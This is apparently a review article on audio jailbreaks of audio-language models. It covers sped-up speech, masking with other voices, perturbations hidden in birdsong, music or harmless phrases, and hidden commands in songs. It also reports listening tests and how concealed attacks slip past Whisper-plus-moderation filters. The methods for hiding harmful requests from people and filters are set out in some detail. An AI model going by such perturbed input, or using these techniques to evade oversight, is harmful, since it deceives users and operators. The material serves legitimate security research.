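| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
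| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +13.3 | +14.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +16.8 | −22.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.4 | +1.5 |

Speed made little difference for most of the models. Many of the changes are only one or two percentage points, which could be chance when each question gets a single try. GPT-4o's rise of 1.5 points, for example, is four more successes in 262 attempts. The choice of judge matters about as much as speed. Three volunteers who marked a sample of answers to the unedited questions counted more successes than Llama Guard 3 did, by up to 4.5 points.

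Only the two SALMONN models showed large changes. Faster speech made the smaller one answer more explicit questions and the larger one far fewer. On the 2,203 questions classed as implicit, it lowered the success rate of both, by 4.2 and 8.4 points. Refusals, misunderstandings and very short answers all count as failures, so the larger SALMONN may have become safer at the higher speed or may just have understood less of the speech.

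Cheng and colleagues also plotted the internal states of three of the models, with similar states placed close together. In all three, the encoder's output grouped the recordings mainly by how they had been edited rather than by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, the recordings had begun to group by meaning by the eighth layer, and the edited and original versions almost coincided near the last layer. In SALMONN-7B, they stayed apart to the last layer. This fits the results in the table, since a model with similar internal states for a fast question and a normal one should respond similarly to both. But the plots cover many kinds of editing besides speed, and they don't prove what caused the pattern.

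Trying many combinations of edits worked better for the attacker. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 262 questions, using different combinations of changes to the voice, loudness, speed and background noise. For 8.4% of the questions, at least one version succeeded against GPT-4o, up from 0.7% with a single try. Some of that increase must come from the extra tries, and none of it can be attributed to speed in particular.

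The voices were synthetic and the models date from 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for today's voice assistants. The figures also measure only the models' refusals. At 1.5 times normal speed, most people listening would have understood the questions.

### The request is still in the recording

Speeding up the quiz reader's question hides it from her companions only while they listen at that speed. Anyone who has the recording can slow it down. If she used plain fast playback, slowing it by the same factor restores the original pitch and timing. Saving the fast version may remove some of the highest frequencies. A file with 24,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 12,000 hertz, so at double speed everything that was originally above 6,000 hertz is lost. That would dull a few consonants but leave most speech easy to understand, much as a telephone call does.

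Time compression is harder to undo exactly because the program has discarded pieces of the wave. Stretching the recording fills the gaps with copies of what is left, which can sound rough. But most of the discarded pieces were near-repeats of their neighbours, so the words should usually be recoverable. In the experiments with inserted silence, listeners recovered many of the missing words even though the silence added no information and did not slow the sounds themselves, which is indirect evidence that the compressed speech still contained those words.

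A bystander can't slow the speech back down unless he has recorded it. An operator who stores the audio can, and so can a filter that runs its recogniser at more than one speed. Neither requires the attacker's exact speed-up factor, because both can try several speeds and pick the one that produces sensible sentences.

The attacker could compress the speech so severely that a listener couldn't recover the words by slowing it down. But then the model couldn't recover them either, so the compressed speech would have no advantage over a harmless recording as a starting point.

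## How can harmless speech, sound effects or music take the place of the request?

A sped-up question is still in the recording, and anyone with a copy can slow it down again. The quiz reader could instead cover her question with other sound, such as voices or loud music, so that her companions can't pick it out, though a careful listener or someone with the right software might still uncover it. Or she could start from a recording that never contained the question, so there would be none to uncover. Either recording might sound like chatter or a tune to someone in the room.

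### Covering a request with other sound

One sound can hide another when the two overlap in frequency and time. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* explains that both sounds then stimulate the same part of the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, so the listener can't hear one of them. Hearing scientists call this energetic masking. A coffee grinder drowns out a sentence this way, and a violin note can hide a faint perturbation. A crowd masks speech better than one person does because each extra voice fills more of the gaps. People with normal hearing can catch words when a single competing voice gets quieter, according to *Interactions among talker sex, masker number, and masker intelligibility in speech-on-speech recognition*.

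Other voices also interfere in ways that overlap can't explain, which hearing scientists call informational masking. *Do Age and Linguistic Status Alter the Effect of Sound Source Diffuseness* describes three sources of it. The other speech competes for listeners' attention, its words interfere with the ones they want to hear if they understand its language, and dividing their attention takes mental effort. Steady noise does little of this. *The Interaction of Target and Masker Speech in Competing Speech Perception* notes that people typically find speech harder to follow against other speech than against noise. According to *The Effect of Age, Type of Noise, and Cochlear Implants*, they also get used to steady noise more easily than to a few people talking, whose words they may mistake for those of the person they are trying to follow.

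Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, found a way to distinguish energetic from informational masking. Their listeners tried to follow one voice while two or four others spoke. The task was hardest when all the talkers were the same sex, spoke intelligibly and seemed to be in the same place. Listeners did better when the other talkers were of the opposite sex, when their speech was played backwards, or when it came from a different direction.

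Kidd and colleagues then divided each mixture into small pieces by time and frequency, deleted every piece in which the other voices were stronger than the target, and played the rest. Listeners now did equally well in the hard version and the easier ones. The other voices must therefore have covered about as much of the target speech in every version, and the hard version was harder because people had more trouble telling which sounds belonged to the target.

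Voices that resemble the target interfere most. *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers* describes an experiment with two competing talkers. Making one of them unintelligible helped listeners only slightly, apparently because the other still sounded so much like the target.

The two kinds of masking aren't perfectly distinct. Reversed speech has the same energy as ordinary speech but no meaning. *Noises on*, a discussion of how the brain handles noise, points out that reversal also changes the shape of the sound. Natural speech has many sudden onsets followed by slower decays, and nerve cells respond well to sudden onsets. Reversed speech builds up slowly instead, so any improvement may not come only from removing the meaning.

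These experiments suggest that the quiz reader should hide her question under the meaningful speech of two people who sound like her, and play all three voices from one loudspeaker so that listeners can't use direction to tell them apart. This might work even better on a bystander than on the participants, who knew they were supposed to follow a particular voice.

But the model receives the same mixture, in which each sample is a sum of the voices and doesn't show how much came from each. Where the cover is much stronger than the question at the same frequency, neither a person nor a machine has much of the question left to use. Informational masking is more promising for an attacker, because Kidd and colleagues' result implies that usable speech can remain in a mixture that people fail to follow. Tests such as SACRED-Bench, which includes overlapping speech, are needed to find out whether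 a model can use that speech. If the model can recover the question, though, an operator's software may be able to recover it too.

### Disguising the perturbation but not the request

*ADVWAVE* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024), which appeared before Chen and colleagues' AudioJailbreak, used environmental sound to disguise a perturbation but left the request audible. Kang, Xu and Li took a recording of a harmful spoken request and added a short sound after it, which they shaped to resemble a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. They left the request unchanged because even small changes to speech can alter its syllables. The attack succeeded 74.6% of the time on average against three open models, as judged by a language model, compared with 19.7% for the same spoken requests with nothing added.

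Kang and colleagues measured stealth by averaging three scores, based on how strong the added noise was, how closely the frequencies in the recording matched the original, and a human rating of how obvious the attempt sounded. Their recordings averaged 0.713 out of 1. The unaltered harmful requests scored a perfect 1.000, although anyone could hear what they asked for, because the score measures how well an attacker hides the tampering rather than the intent.

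### Recordings that never contained the request

Chen and colleagues left the spoken request out of the recording altogether. A bystander can replay such a recording, slow it down or listen on headphones without finding harmful words, because nobody spoke any. Most listeners in their study found no harmful instruction, but they heard the clips in isolation. In a kitchen or at an information desk, a recording that sounds harmless can still raise suspicion if people see no reason for it to be playing there.

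Harmless speech helps the attacker because its meaning is innocent. Chen and colleagues took their examples from a public collection of everyday instructions to language models, and the quiz reader's recorded question about the largest planet is similar. But such a question has to suit the occasion. If the attacker is a bystander and the user has just asked for a recipe, a second voice asking about planets is strange, and the user knows that he didn't say it. He may also hear a crackle behind the words, because a perturbation is harder to conceal in speech than in music.

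An attacker who uses sound effects doesn't have to give them a meaning. Chen and colleagues used recordings of everyday sounds such as birds, car horns and rain, reasoning that people hear them too often to be suspicious. Rain also resembles noise, so it probably hides a hiss better than the silence between bird calls does. But the sound has to suit its surroundings. Rain would seem odd on a dry day, as would a car horn in an upstairs meeting room. Timing can be just as revealing, for example if birdsong starts whenever someone finishes talking to a smart speaker.

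People are used to hearing music that they didn't choose, in shops and cafés or while on hold. Chen and colleagues used only music without lyrics, from a research collection that ranges from country to heavy metal. Such music has no words that could puzzle a listener or appear in a transcript. A well-known piece carries a risk, however, because listeners can compare it with the version they remember. In Qin and colleagues' study, listeners were better at spotting altered speech when they could compare it with an untouched version. Music that starts abruptly after every question would also attract attention, even if it had no audible distortion.

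An attacker who uses shorter carriers may lose some of this cover. Chen and colleagues tested half-second carriers that the weak adversary plays after a user's question, and harmless speech, sound effects and music all still succeeded every time. But at five syllables a second, half a second of speech holds only two or three syllables, too few for a question about planets. The user would hear a fragment of speech or a brief burst of sound that no longer has an innocent explanation.

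Chen and colleagues play their sound after the user finishes speaking, because people who hear another sound over their own voice may stop and start again. Some earlier attacks on speech recognisers played their sound while the person was still talking.

The carrier also doesn't conceal the reply. If the model reads out the quiz answer in response to a question about planets, everyone in the room learns what the recording was for. The quiz reader can avoid this by using headphones or getting a written reply. A bystander who wants the model to insult its user needs the user to hear the reply, so the carrier only has to hide the request until the model starts speaking.

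### Songs as carriers for spoken commands

Researchers were hiding commands in music before attacks on large audio-language models began. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that a speech recogniser transcribed a command, such as "open the door", while people heard only the song. They chose songs partly because people play them everywhere and share them online, so one recording could reach many devices, and partly because they expected a song to make the command harder to notice.

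Yuan and colleagues avoided songs with lyrics similar to the command, because hearing "open the door" could alert the person the attack was meant to fool. They also prioritised the song's quality over reliable recognition, because a short command fits into a song several times and the recogniser needs to pick it up only once.

The researchers made over 200 of these songs. The attack always succeeded when the speech recogniser Kaldi received the songs as files, and 96% of the time when a loudspeaker played them. In an online study with more than 200 participants, nobody identified the commands. This is good evidence that people can listen to an altered song without hearing the hidden words, but the commands were short and Kaldi only had to transcribe them.

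CommanderSong works only if the command appears in the transcript, where an operator or a filter could read it. AudioJailbreak doesn't need the harmful request to appear in any transcript, because an end-to-end model responds to the sound. Chen and colleagues think that attacks like CommanderSong could be adapted to cascaded models by making the recogniser output the text of a written jailbreak. They expect this to fail against end-to-end models, where written jailbreaks rarely worked when a synthetic voice read them aloud.

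### Where the harmful instruction goes

If the carrier is a recording of rain, the perturbation has to determine what the model talks about. A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each of which depends on the input and the text written so far, so the beginning of a reply strongly influences the rest. Attackers therefore choose an opening in advance and compute a perturbation that makes the model likely to produce it.

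For the quiz reader, the opening could be "Today's answer is". The newspaper has told the model the answer and instructed it not to reveal it. Once the model has written those three words, the most natural continuation is the answer. The sound of rain contains no question, but the opening identifies the subject, as a question would have.

Chen and colleagues used openings for the model's reply in which it agrees to help and names the task. A carrier recording of a spoken request shares its subject with the opening, but if the carrier is harmless speech, birdsong or music, only the opening names the subject. The attacker chooses this opening before computing the perturbation. The features that the encoder extracts from the altered recording then push the language model towards the chosen words. The perturbation does not need to contain an instruction that a person could pick out.

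A reply may open by offering help and then contain nothing useful. The classifier that scored the strong adversary's attacks was designed not to count such a reply as a success. The weak adversary doesn't have this problem, because he only wants the model to output the fixed refusal.

The choice of carrier can affect how often the attack succeeds as well as how well it is hidden. Against Qwen2-Audio, the strong adversary's attempts succeeded 67.5% of the time with harmless speech, 88.2% with music and 94.4% with sound effects. One possible reason is that when the carrier is a harmless question, the perturbation has to stop the model from answering it, whereas birdsong contains no question to answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the order may be different for other models.

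### What the signal means to a model

In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) tried to find out how a model interprets a signal that people hear as meaningless noise. They used SALMONN-7B, which processes sound with one component from the speech recogniser Whisper and another called BEATs, which can label sounds as "music" or "static", for example. They tracked Whisper's transcripts and BEATs' labels as a computer gradually altered each recording.

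Unlike attacks that replace the request, this one gave the model the harmful request as text, so the recording only had to stop the model from refusing. Gupta and colleagues therefore aimed the signal at a set of 66 insulting sentences, some about particular groups and some about humanity as a whole, rather than at the answer to a particular request. They then tested the recordings with prompts from a set of 140 that the model normally declined, on subjects including hate speech, violence and illegal activity.

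When Gupta and colleagues let the perturbation grow without limit, Whisper began to transcribe the audio as hostile speech. It first transcribed a piece of music as "Perfect Love", but later as a sentence in which the speaker called himself a bigot. The transcript of someone asking for the highest mountain in the world became a statement about hate "mounting in the world". Many of the transcripts were in the first person, and attacks tended to succeed more often when the language was especially unpleasant. The researchers suggest that the signal gives the model a hostile character to play, which shapes its replies.

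These recordings did contain harmful speech, but only the machine could make it out. The commands that Schönherr and colleagues hid from human listeners were similar, since Kaldi transcribed them as words that people couldn't hear. But Schönherr and colleagues chose the words in advance, while the hostile sentences in Gupta and colleagues' transcripts were a by-product of pushing the model towards insults.

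Hidden speech can't be the whole explanation. When Gupta and colleagues restricted the perturbation to make it hard to notice, Whisper's transcripts and the sound labels didn't change, but the recordings still succeeded with 7% to 40% of the prompts. The model may respond to features of the sound that don't correspond to words, or its refusals may be fragile. Random noise succeeded with 8% of the prompts, which suggests that fragility is at least part of the explanation.

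In the experiments, the choice of carrier also affected how often the attack succeeded. Starting from silence, the attack never succeeded with more than 10% of prompts, but starting from random noise, it succeeded with more than 30%. Gupta and colleagues think the perturbation may need some existing structure in the audio to build on. If so, rain or music would help the attack succeed as well as hide it.

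The sound labels suggest how a listener or a program might detect an unrestricted perturbation. The piece of music was first labelled "music", "tender music" and "sad music", but "static" and "hum" soon appeared among its labels. A listener might well hear the same change. A program that checks for speech might also flag a perturbed recording, because "speech" was eventually among the labels for one in which nobody was speaking.

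These results all come from one model, built on a language model with weak defences against jailbreaks. The model also includes Whisper, so Whisper's transcripts should be fairly close to what the language model received. A separate speech recogniser might transcribe the same noise as different words, or as none.

### One perturbation for one answer

An attacker who leaves out the request loses some flexibility, because a universal perturbation can work for many different requests only if the recording contains the topic of each answer. Chen and colleagues computed such perturbations for plain requests and for sped-up ones.

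That can't work with a recording of rain. Suppose the quiz reader has a perturbation that makes the model begin "Today's answer is", and now she also wants tomorrow's question. She can't ask for it, because the recording has no words, and the perturbation still leads to today's answer. A perturbation that also worked with birdsong would lead to that same answer, so she has to compute another one to get tomorrow's question. Chen and colleagues therefore left harmless speech, sound effects and music out of their tests of universal perturbations for the strong adversary.

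When harmless audio replaces the request, an attacker has to compute a new perturbation for every question. This may be only an inconvenience for a user who has a copy of the model, since computing one took Chen and colleagues 154 seconds on average with one data-centre graphics processor. An attacker without access to the model's internal workings has to compute each perturbation on a different model and hope that it carries over. Chen and colleagues measured how well recordings carry over to other models only for the version with no concealment.

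Replacing the request has no drawback for the weak adversary, who wants the same rude refusal whatever the user asks. Chen and colleagues tested universal perturbations of this kind on Qwen-Audio with everyday questions not used to compute them. Every carrier, including the harmless ones, had a success rate of at least 73%, both across individual attempts and across prompts, where a prompt counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked. Replacement therefore best suits an attacker who wants to spoil a service for other people, and who also most needs to keep the attack unnoticed.

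A single sound can still help with many harmful requests if the requests reach the model separately, for example as text. Gupta and colleagues made a one-second sound to play before other recordings, and typed the requests. The sound succeeded with an average of 28.3% of prompts when played before recordings that they had not used to make it, and with 40% when played alone. It also drew highly toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts. But a text filter can read a typed request, so the attacker can reuse the sound but no longer hides the request, as replacing it with harmless audio would.

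### A harmless phrase and a harmful answer

In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested WhisperInject, an attack hidden in harmless speech, on five open models from the Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma 3n families. They altered recordings of a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?", each to make a model give the answer to one harmful request. On average, the attack succeeded 60% to 78% of the time, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers. The scores differed most on the harder of two sets of requests, where one judge counted 46% of the answers as successes and another counted 75%.

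On the two Qwen models, using "Good morning" or another greeting as the carrier phrase gave results broadly similar to those for the weather question. Dingeto and colleagues had full access to the models and did not test the recordings through a loudspeaker or in background noise, so their figures come from conditions that favour an attacker.

They also had six people listen to altered recordings through headphones, once each, and say whether they sounded like "How's the weather today?" Three people judged each recording, and they always said yes. This shows that the innocent question survived the alteration, which is necessary for an attack that relies on its meaning. But the listeners knew which phrase to expect, and the researchers told them to concentrate on the content. The researchers did not ask whether they heard noise or suspected tampering, so a person who heard the question clearly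 through loud static could also have answered yes.

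## Do people notice the hidden intent?

The six people who checked WhisperInject's recordings knew which innocent phrase to listen for. The main evidence that concealment works on people comes from a more open listening test by Chen and colleagues. Participants had to decide whether each recording contained an instruction and, if so, whether the instruction was harmful.

### The listening test

Chen and colleagues recruited 30 English speakers through Credamo, an online survey platform that doesn't let researchers collect demographic details. For each recording, participants chose one of four answers: no instruction, a harmful instruction, an unharmful instruction, or an instruction that was present but unclear. Each question came with a note defining "harmful" as violating human ethical standards, for example by hurting others or stealing. Participants had no time limit.

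The researchers picked three recordings at random from each of nine categories. One category contained plain harmful requests, and another contained attacks in which a perturbation accompanied the spoken request without concealment. Four categories each hid the intent in a different way, using sped-up speech, harmless speech, sound effects or music. The other three were earlier attacks: VoiceJailbreak, which puts the request inside a fictional story, and SpeechGuard and Abusing, which both add a computed perturbation.

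Chen and colleagues also inserted three silent clips to check that people were paying attention. They kept only the people who answered "no instruction" to all three, and paid them a dollar each. Those who passed averaged 17 minutes on the task, compared with 9 for those who failed.

| Recording | Answer | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Harmful | 77% |
| Attack without concealment | Harmful | 83% |
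| SpeechGuard | Harmful | 79% |
| Abusing | Harmful | 65% |
| VoiceJailbreak | Harmful | 61% |
| Sped-up speech | Unclear | 65% |
| Harmless speech | Unharmful | 73% |
| Sound effects | No instruction | 90% |
| Music | No instruction | 90% |

Listeners usually recognised a harmful request when nothing hid it. They answered "harmful" for at most 35% of the sped-up attacks, 27% of those using harmless speech, and 10% of those using sound effects or music. These upper limits are the percentages left after subtracting the other answers.

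Listeners called only 77% of the plain requests harmful. Some may have misheard the synthetic voice, or thought a request less serious than the researchers did. The baseline for judging concealment is therefore 77%, not 100%. Adding a perturbation did not hide the request, since listeners called slightly more of those recordings harmful.

The check with silent clips would not catch someone whose loudspeaker was off. That person would answer "no instruction" every time and pass, which would make the sound effects and music seem better hidden than they were. There can't have been many such people, because at most 17% of the judgements of unconcealed attacks were something other than "harmful".

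### How precise are the figures?

Thirty people judging three recordings each make 90 judgements per category. If all 90 were independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p would be

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 90)

Listeners found 65% of the sped-up attacks unclear, but the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 75%.

The real margin is wider because the judgements aren't independent. A person with sharp hearing will probably do well on all three sped-up recordings. And if one of those recordings happens to contain an easily recognised word, it will be clearer to everyone. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by

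1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements in each group and ρ (rho) is how strongly judgements in the same group resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose that everyone heard the same three recordings, so that m is 30, and that ρ is only 0.1. The 90 judgements are then worth about 23 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 20 points. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows that a slight resemblance matters a great deal when there are so few recordings.

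An experiment on music suggests that how often people miss an added sound can vary widely between recordings. Utz, Knauss and Carbon (2022), in *The unnoticed zoo*, added animal sounds to ten well-known pieces and had 36 people count things like drum beats or particular words while they listened. People missed the animals 31% of the time on average, but the rate was 4% for a lion in Smetana's *The Moldau* and 69% for a wolf in "Ain't No Sunshine". If the experiment had used only three of the ten pieces, the average could have been anywhere from 9% to 54%, depending on which three.

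The study may also have had slightly fewer than 30 listeners. No whole number of answers out of 90 rounds to 65%, since 58 gives 64% and 59 gives 66%. With 28 listeners, and so 84 answers, every figure in the table is possible and the margins would hardly change. Chen and colleagues may have counted the 30 before they excluded anyone, but a small rounding error would explain the mismatch equally well.

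The broad result still holds, because sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap between 83% "harmful" answers for unconcealed attacks and at most 10% for music. Smaller differences, such as the one between VoiceJailbreak's 61% and SpeechGuard's 79%, are much less certain. The figures also don't rank the four kinds of concealment, because "unclear", "unharmful" and "no instruction" have different consequences for an attacker.

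### Odd and malicious

The 90% for sound effects and music shows that people heard no request in the recordings, but it doesn't measure how natural they sounded. A listener who finds a recording very strange, such as birdsong half buried in static, should still answer "no instruction" if they can't hear one. The same is true of pure static or silence. Chen and colleagues never asked whether anything sounded odd, and they acknowledge that their perturbations may be unnatural.

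The test included plain harmful requests for comparison, but no unaltered music, sound effects or harmless speech. Without those, readers can't tell whether the perturbation caused the remaining 10% of answers for music or whether people thought they heard instructions because they were listening for them.

The second explanation is plausible. In *The impact of prior knowledge on perceiving vocal elements in MIDI-converted music*, Metcalfe and Harris (2025) turned unfamiliar songs into piano notes and told 14 people to hold down a key whenever they heard words. Six reported more than a second of words in clips made from purely instrumental passages.

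Sped-up speech raises a different problem, because it hides what the instruction says but not that someone gave one. Participants who answered "unclear" could still have been suspicious, since they had noticed an instruction and couldn't make it out. The quiz reader's companions would likewise know that she had played some kind of speech to the machine, and they could ask her what it was.

It is also surprising that so many of these recordings were unclear, because most people can follow clean speech at about double speed, which Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments. The perturbation probably made the words harder to follow, although it didn't drown them out at normal speed in the unconcealed attacks. The method of speeding up the speech and the listeners' command of English may also have contributed. If noise was part of the reason, both the gabbled speech and the crackle behind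 it could strike a bystander as strange.

With harmless speech, most listeners heard an instruction and thought it innocent, which helps an attacker only where such a question would seem natural.

*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) also tested whether people notice the sound itself, using jailbreak signals close to the upper limit of human hearing mixed into background sound. The 32 participants sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and took a standard ABX test, in which they heard two reference sounds, A and B, and then said which one matched a third, X. One reference contained only background sound, and the other also contained the attack. There was no evidence that participants could reliably tell them apart in any of the environments tested.

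That test would detect a crackle that Chen and colleagues' test does not count, but it would not detect a clearly audible request that is in both A and B. An attack on a victim who is in the room has to pass both tests, and Chen and colleagues ran only the test of whether people notice the intent.

### Listeners with something else to do

Participants in Chen and colleagues' test knew they were listening for instructions and had time to consider each recording. Someone cooking dinner near a smart speaker isn't listening for them, and people often miss clearly audible sounds when their attention is elsewhere, an effect psychologists call inattentional deafness.

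Utz and colleagues checked whether their listeners had missed the animals for this reason. After each piece, they asked whether anything had seemed odd. They later replayed the pieces in which a listener had reported nothing, without the counting task, and classed an animal as missed only if the listener now heard it and was sure they had not heard it the first time. More than a third of the misses came after the listener had already noticed an animal in another piece.

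In an earlier experiment that Utz and colleagues describe, researchers added a 20-second electric guitar solo to the opening of Strauss's *Also sprach Zarathustra*. Of the people counting drum beats, 57% missed the solo, compared with 19% of those who were only listening to the music.

Some of Utz and colleagues' participants heard an animal but assumed it was part of the music. The researchers counted these cases as detections, and they excluded pieces that a listener didn't know, because an unfamiliar piece might really contain animal sounds. A bystander could similarly notice a perturbation but blame it on a scratchy recording or a cheap loudspeaker, without suspecting anyone.

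All this suggests that distracted bystanders would notice less than Chen and colleagues' participants did. But the weak adversary's victim has just asked a question and is waiting for the reply, so he is already paying attention to the device under attack.

What a user is listening for may also affect what he notices. Utz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed one of two conversations while a man walked through the scene saying "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. He was missed by 70% of those following the women's conversation but only 10% of those following the men's. A user waiting for a voice might therefore notice a stranger's question sooner than rain. The evidence is mixed, however. When Utz and colleagues compared animal sounds that were close in pitch to the sounds people were counting with animal sounds that were not, they found no reliable difference in how often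 people missed them.

### Knowing what to listen for

Listeners can hear apparent noise as speech when they know what to expect. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech* demonstrates this with sentences reduced to a few changing tones. Most people who hear one for the first time describe whistles or science-fiction sounds, but after hearing the original sentence, they can fully understand the same tones as speech. *Early recognition of speech* adds that listeners don't organise such tones into speech automatically and need to pay attention.

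Listeners called 65% of the sped-up attacks unclear, but they had no idea what each recording was about. The quiz reader's companions may well know that she wants the answer, which could help them understand the recording. In *Prediction Errors but Not Sharpened Signals Simulate Multivoxel fMRI Patterns*, people reported 84% of degraded spoken words correctly when they had just read the same word, compared with 63% after reading a neutral text. Some of that gain may be guesswork, and a companion would know only the topic, not the exact words, so he would probably benefit less.

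The timing of the hint also matters. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013) found that written text made speech seem clearer mainly when people read it before hearing the speech. The benefit declined once the text appeared more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began. A companion who works out only afterwards what the reader was doing may therefore be unable to recover her question from memory, though he could understand it if she played it again.

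A vague expectation of hearing voices has a less certain effect. *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia* discusses an earlier experiment in which people heard more voices in ambiguous sounds after researchers told them the study used paranormal recordings. The paper's own study had more participants and found no such effect. Its listeners also identified very few words correctly in the degraded speech, so expecting speech helps little when the sound is bad enough.

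Some people notice hidden speech without any hint. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* reports an experiment in which 134 healthy people listened to heavily altered speech without knowing that it was speech. Those more prone to hearing voices in daily life were more likely to recognise it, and they could recall words from it, so they weren't imagining the speech. An attacker can't know whether such a person is in the room.

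Expectation can also make people hear speech that isn't there, according to *False but phonologically plausible linguistic priors induce cross-linguistic auditory illusions*. A listener who suspects that a recording hides a particular question might "hear" it in fast speech about something else, so their report wouldn't be good evidence of what the recording contained.

Chen and colleagues' test may have led participants to expect harmful requests. In *Novel Evidence That Attributing Affectively Salient Signal to Random Noise*, researchers mixed clips of clear speech in with white noise to make participants expect speech. If each of Chen and colleagues' participants heard all nine categories, 15 of the 27 clips with sound contained a harmful request spoken at normal speed. After hearing several of those, a listener would be more likely than an ordinary bystander to suspect a strange recording.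 These listeners still missed the harmful intent in most of the concealed attacks, which suggests that the concealment is effective.

### The reply

Chen and colleagues' participants heard only the attack recordings, not the model's replies. The recordings also seem to have come from attacks by the strong adversary. In an attack by the weak adversary, the victim asks a question, then hears the attack and the model's answer.

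In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how many stars there are in the solar system and gets a rude refusal, which the user will certainly notice. The researchers also tried to produce an insult about the user's appearance, a promise of quick riches and false medical advice. An insult is easy to notice, but a user who had asked about money might take the promise of riches as a real answer.

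A user who notices a bad reply still has to connect it with the sound that came before it. They may blame the assistant instead, much as Chen and colleagues expect users to blame technical problems for a long delay. An attacker trying to damage the company's reputation would want users to blame the assistant. Users can make the connection more easily if the same thing happens repeatedly.

Replaying a recording is especially risky for the attacker when the speech is sped up. In Chen and colleagues' attacks on other people's conversations, the sped-up voice tells the model what to say, so the model's reply includes some of the hidden words at normal speed. If the attacker plays the recording again, the user already knows part of what to listen for.

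## Do automated filters notice it?

The quiz reader may be alone when she plays her recording, so the newspaper can't rely on a bystander to object. It could instead put an automated filter between her and the model. The most common kind of filter works from a transcript, and each method of concealment degrades that transcript in a different way.

### From sound to score

In transcript-based moderation, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a classifier scores how harmful the text appears, often between 0 and 1. The operator's software then blocks anything that scores above a limit the operator has chosen.

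The classifier can't restore words that the recogniser left out or got wrong. Suppose the newspaper has trained its own classifier to block requests for the quiz answer, since a general moderation service wouldn't normally block them. If the reader speaks normally, the transcript is "What is today's quiz answer?" and the classifier blocks it. If she speeds up the question and the recogniser returns "What is today's kids dancer?", the classifier will probably give it a low score.

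Recognisers make more of these mistakes as speech gets faster, but the attacker benefits only if the model does better than the filter's recogniser. She has an advantage because she computes the perturbation to work on the model, and it doesn't help the recogniser.

### Words that nobody spoke

Birdsong and instrumental music contain no speech to transcribe. As *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, the correct transcript is empty, so any text is invented. The speech recogniser Whisper often produces text for such recordings anyway.

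Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of silence, noise, animals, machines and other everyday sounds. They had removed every clip whose tags suggested a human voice. They had also removed all music, because the tags didn't reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. Whisper still produced words for 40.3% of the clips. About 35% of these outputs were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", which the researchers attribute largely to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

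How often Whisper invented words depended more on the length of a clip than on the type of sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 clips to fixed lengths, Whisper invented words for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found much higher rates with the same version of Whisper. It produced words for 89.9% of 1,168 sound clips with no voice in them, and for 97.0% of 600 music clips, though some of the music may have included singing. The gap probably comes from the choice of clips and from Whisper's settings, because both studies counted only words as output, not the lone full stops that some researchers include. Barański and colleagues fixed the language to English and kept most of the default settings, while Zolkepli left the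 language open and switched off one of Whisper's built-in fallbacks. According to Zolkepli, companies that run Whisper on other software may lose several such safeguards.

Most of the invented phrases are polite, such as "thank you", so a filter would let the birdsong through. But Barański and colleagues also found an obscene threat among them, and a filter might block a harmless user if rain on the window produced a transcript like that.

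An operator can reduce these inventions with a voice activity detector, a program that passes on only the parts of a recording that contain speech. Barański and colleagues tested one on recordings of speech with other sounds added before or after it, and the share of transcripts with detectable inventions fell from about 21% to 0.2%. But the detector doesn't help against an attack hidden in music, because the filter then receives an empty line instead of "thank you" and still has nothing to block.

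Training a recogniser to produce less text can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had tuned for Malay, partly on audio without speech. It produced words for only 9.3% of the voice-free sound clips, but it recovered 41.1% of short phrases spoken by synthetic voices in 83 languages, compared with 69.8% for the original large-v3. Some of that loss must come from the focus on Malay. But Zolkepli saw the same trade-off across five versions of Whisper, and a filter that misses more speech will also miss more spoken requests.

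The perturbation could itself produce incriminating words. When Gupta and colleagues used an unrestricted perturbation to elicit insulting sentences, Whisper transcribed music as hostile speech, which a filter might well have blocked. An attacker who seeks a different kind of reply may not have this problem.

### A test with a real moderation service

Chen and colleagues tested such a filter by transcribing their recordings with Whisper large-v3 and scoring the text with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Without concealment, the score was above 0.7 for the strong adversary and above 0.3 for the weak one. With concealment, it dropped sharply, in most cases to nearly 0. The transcripts of the altered birdsong and music evidently didn't contain the kind of hostile speech that Gupta and colleagues saw.

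Sped-up speech was the exception, although it still scored 0.35 at double speed, the setting in the main experiments. At triple speed the score fell to 0.02, and Chen and colleagues report that the attack continued to succeed in every attempt.

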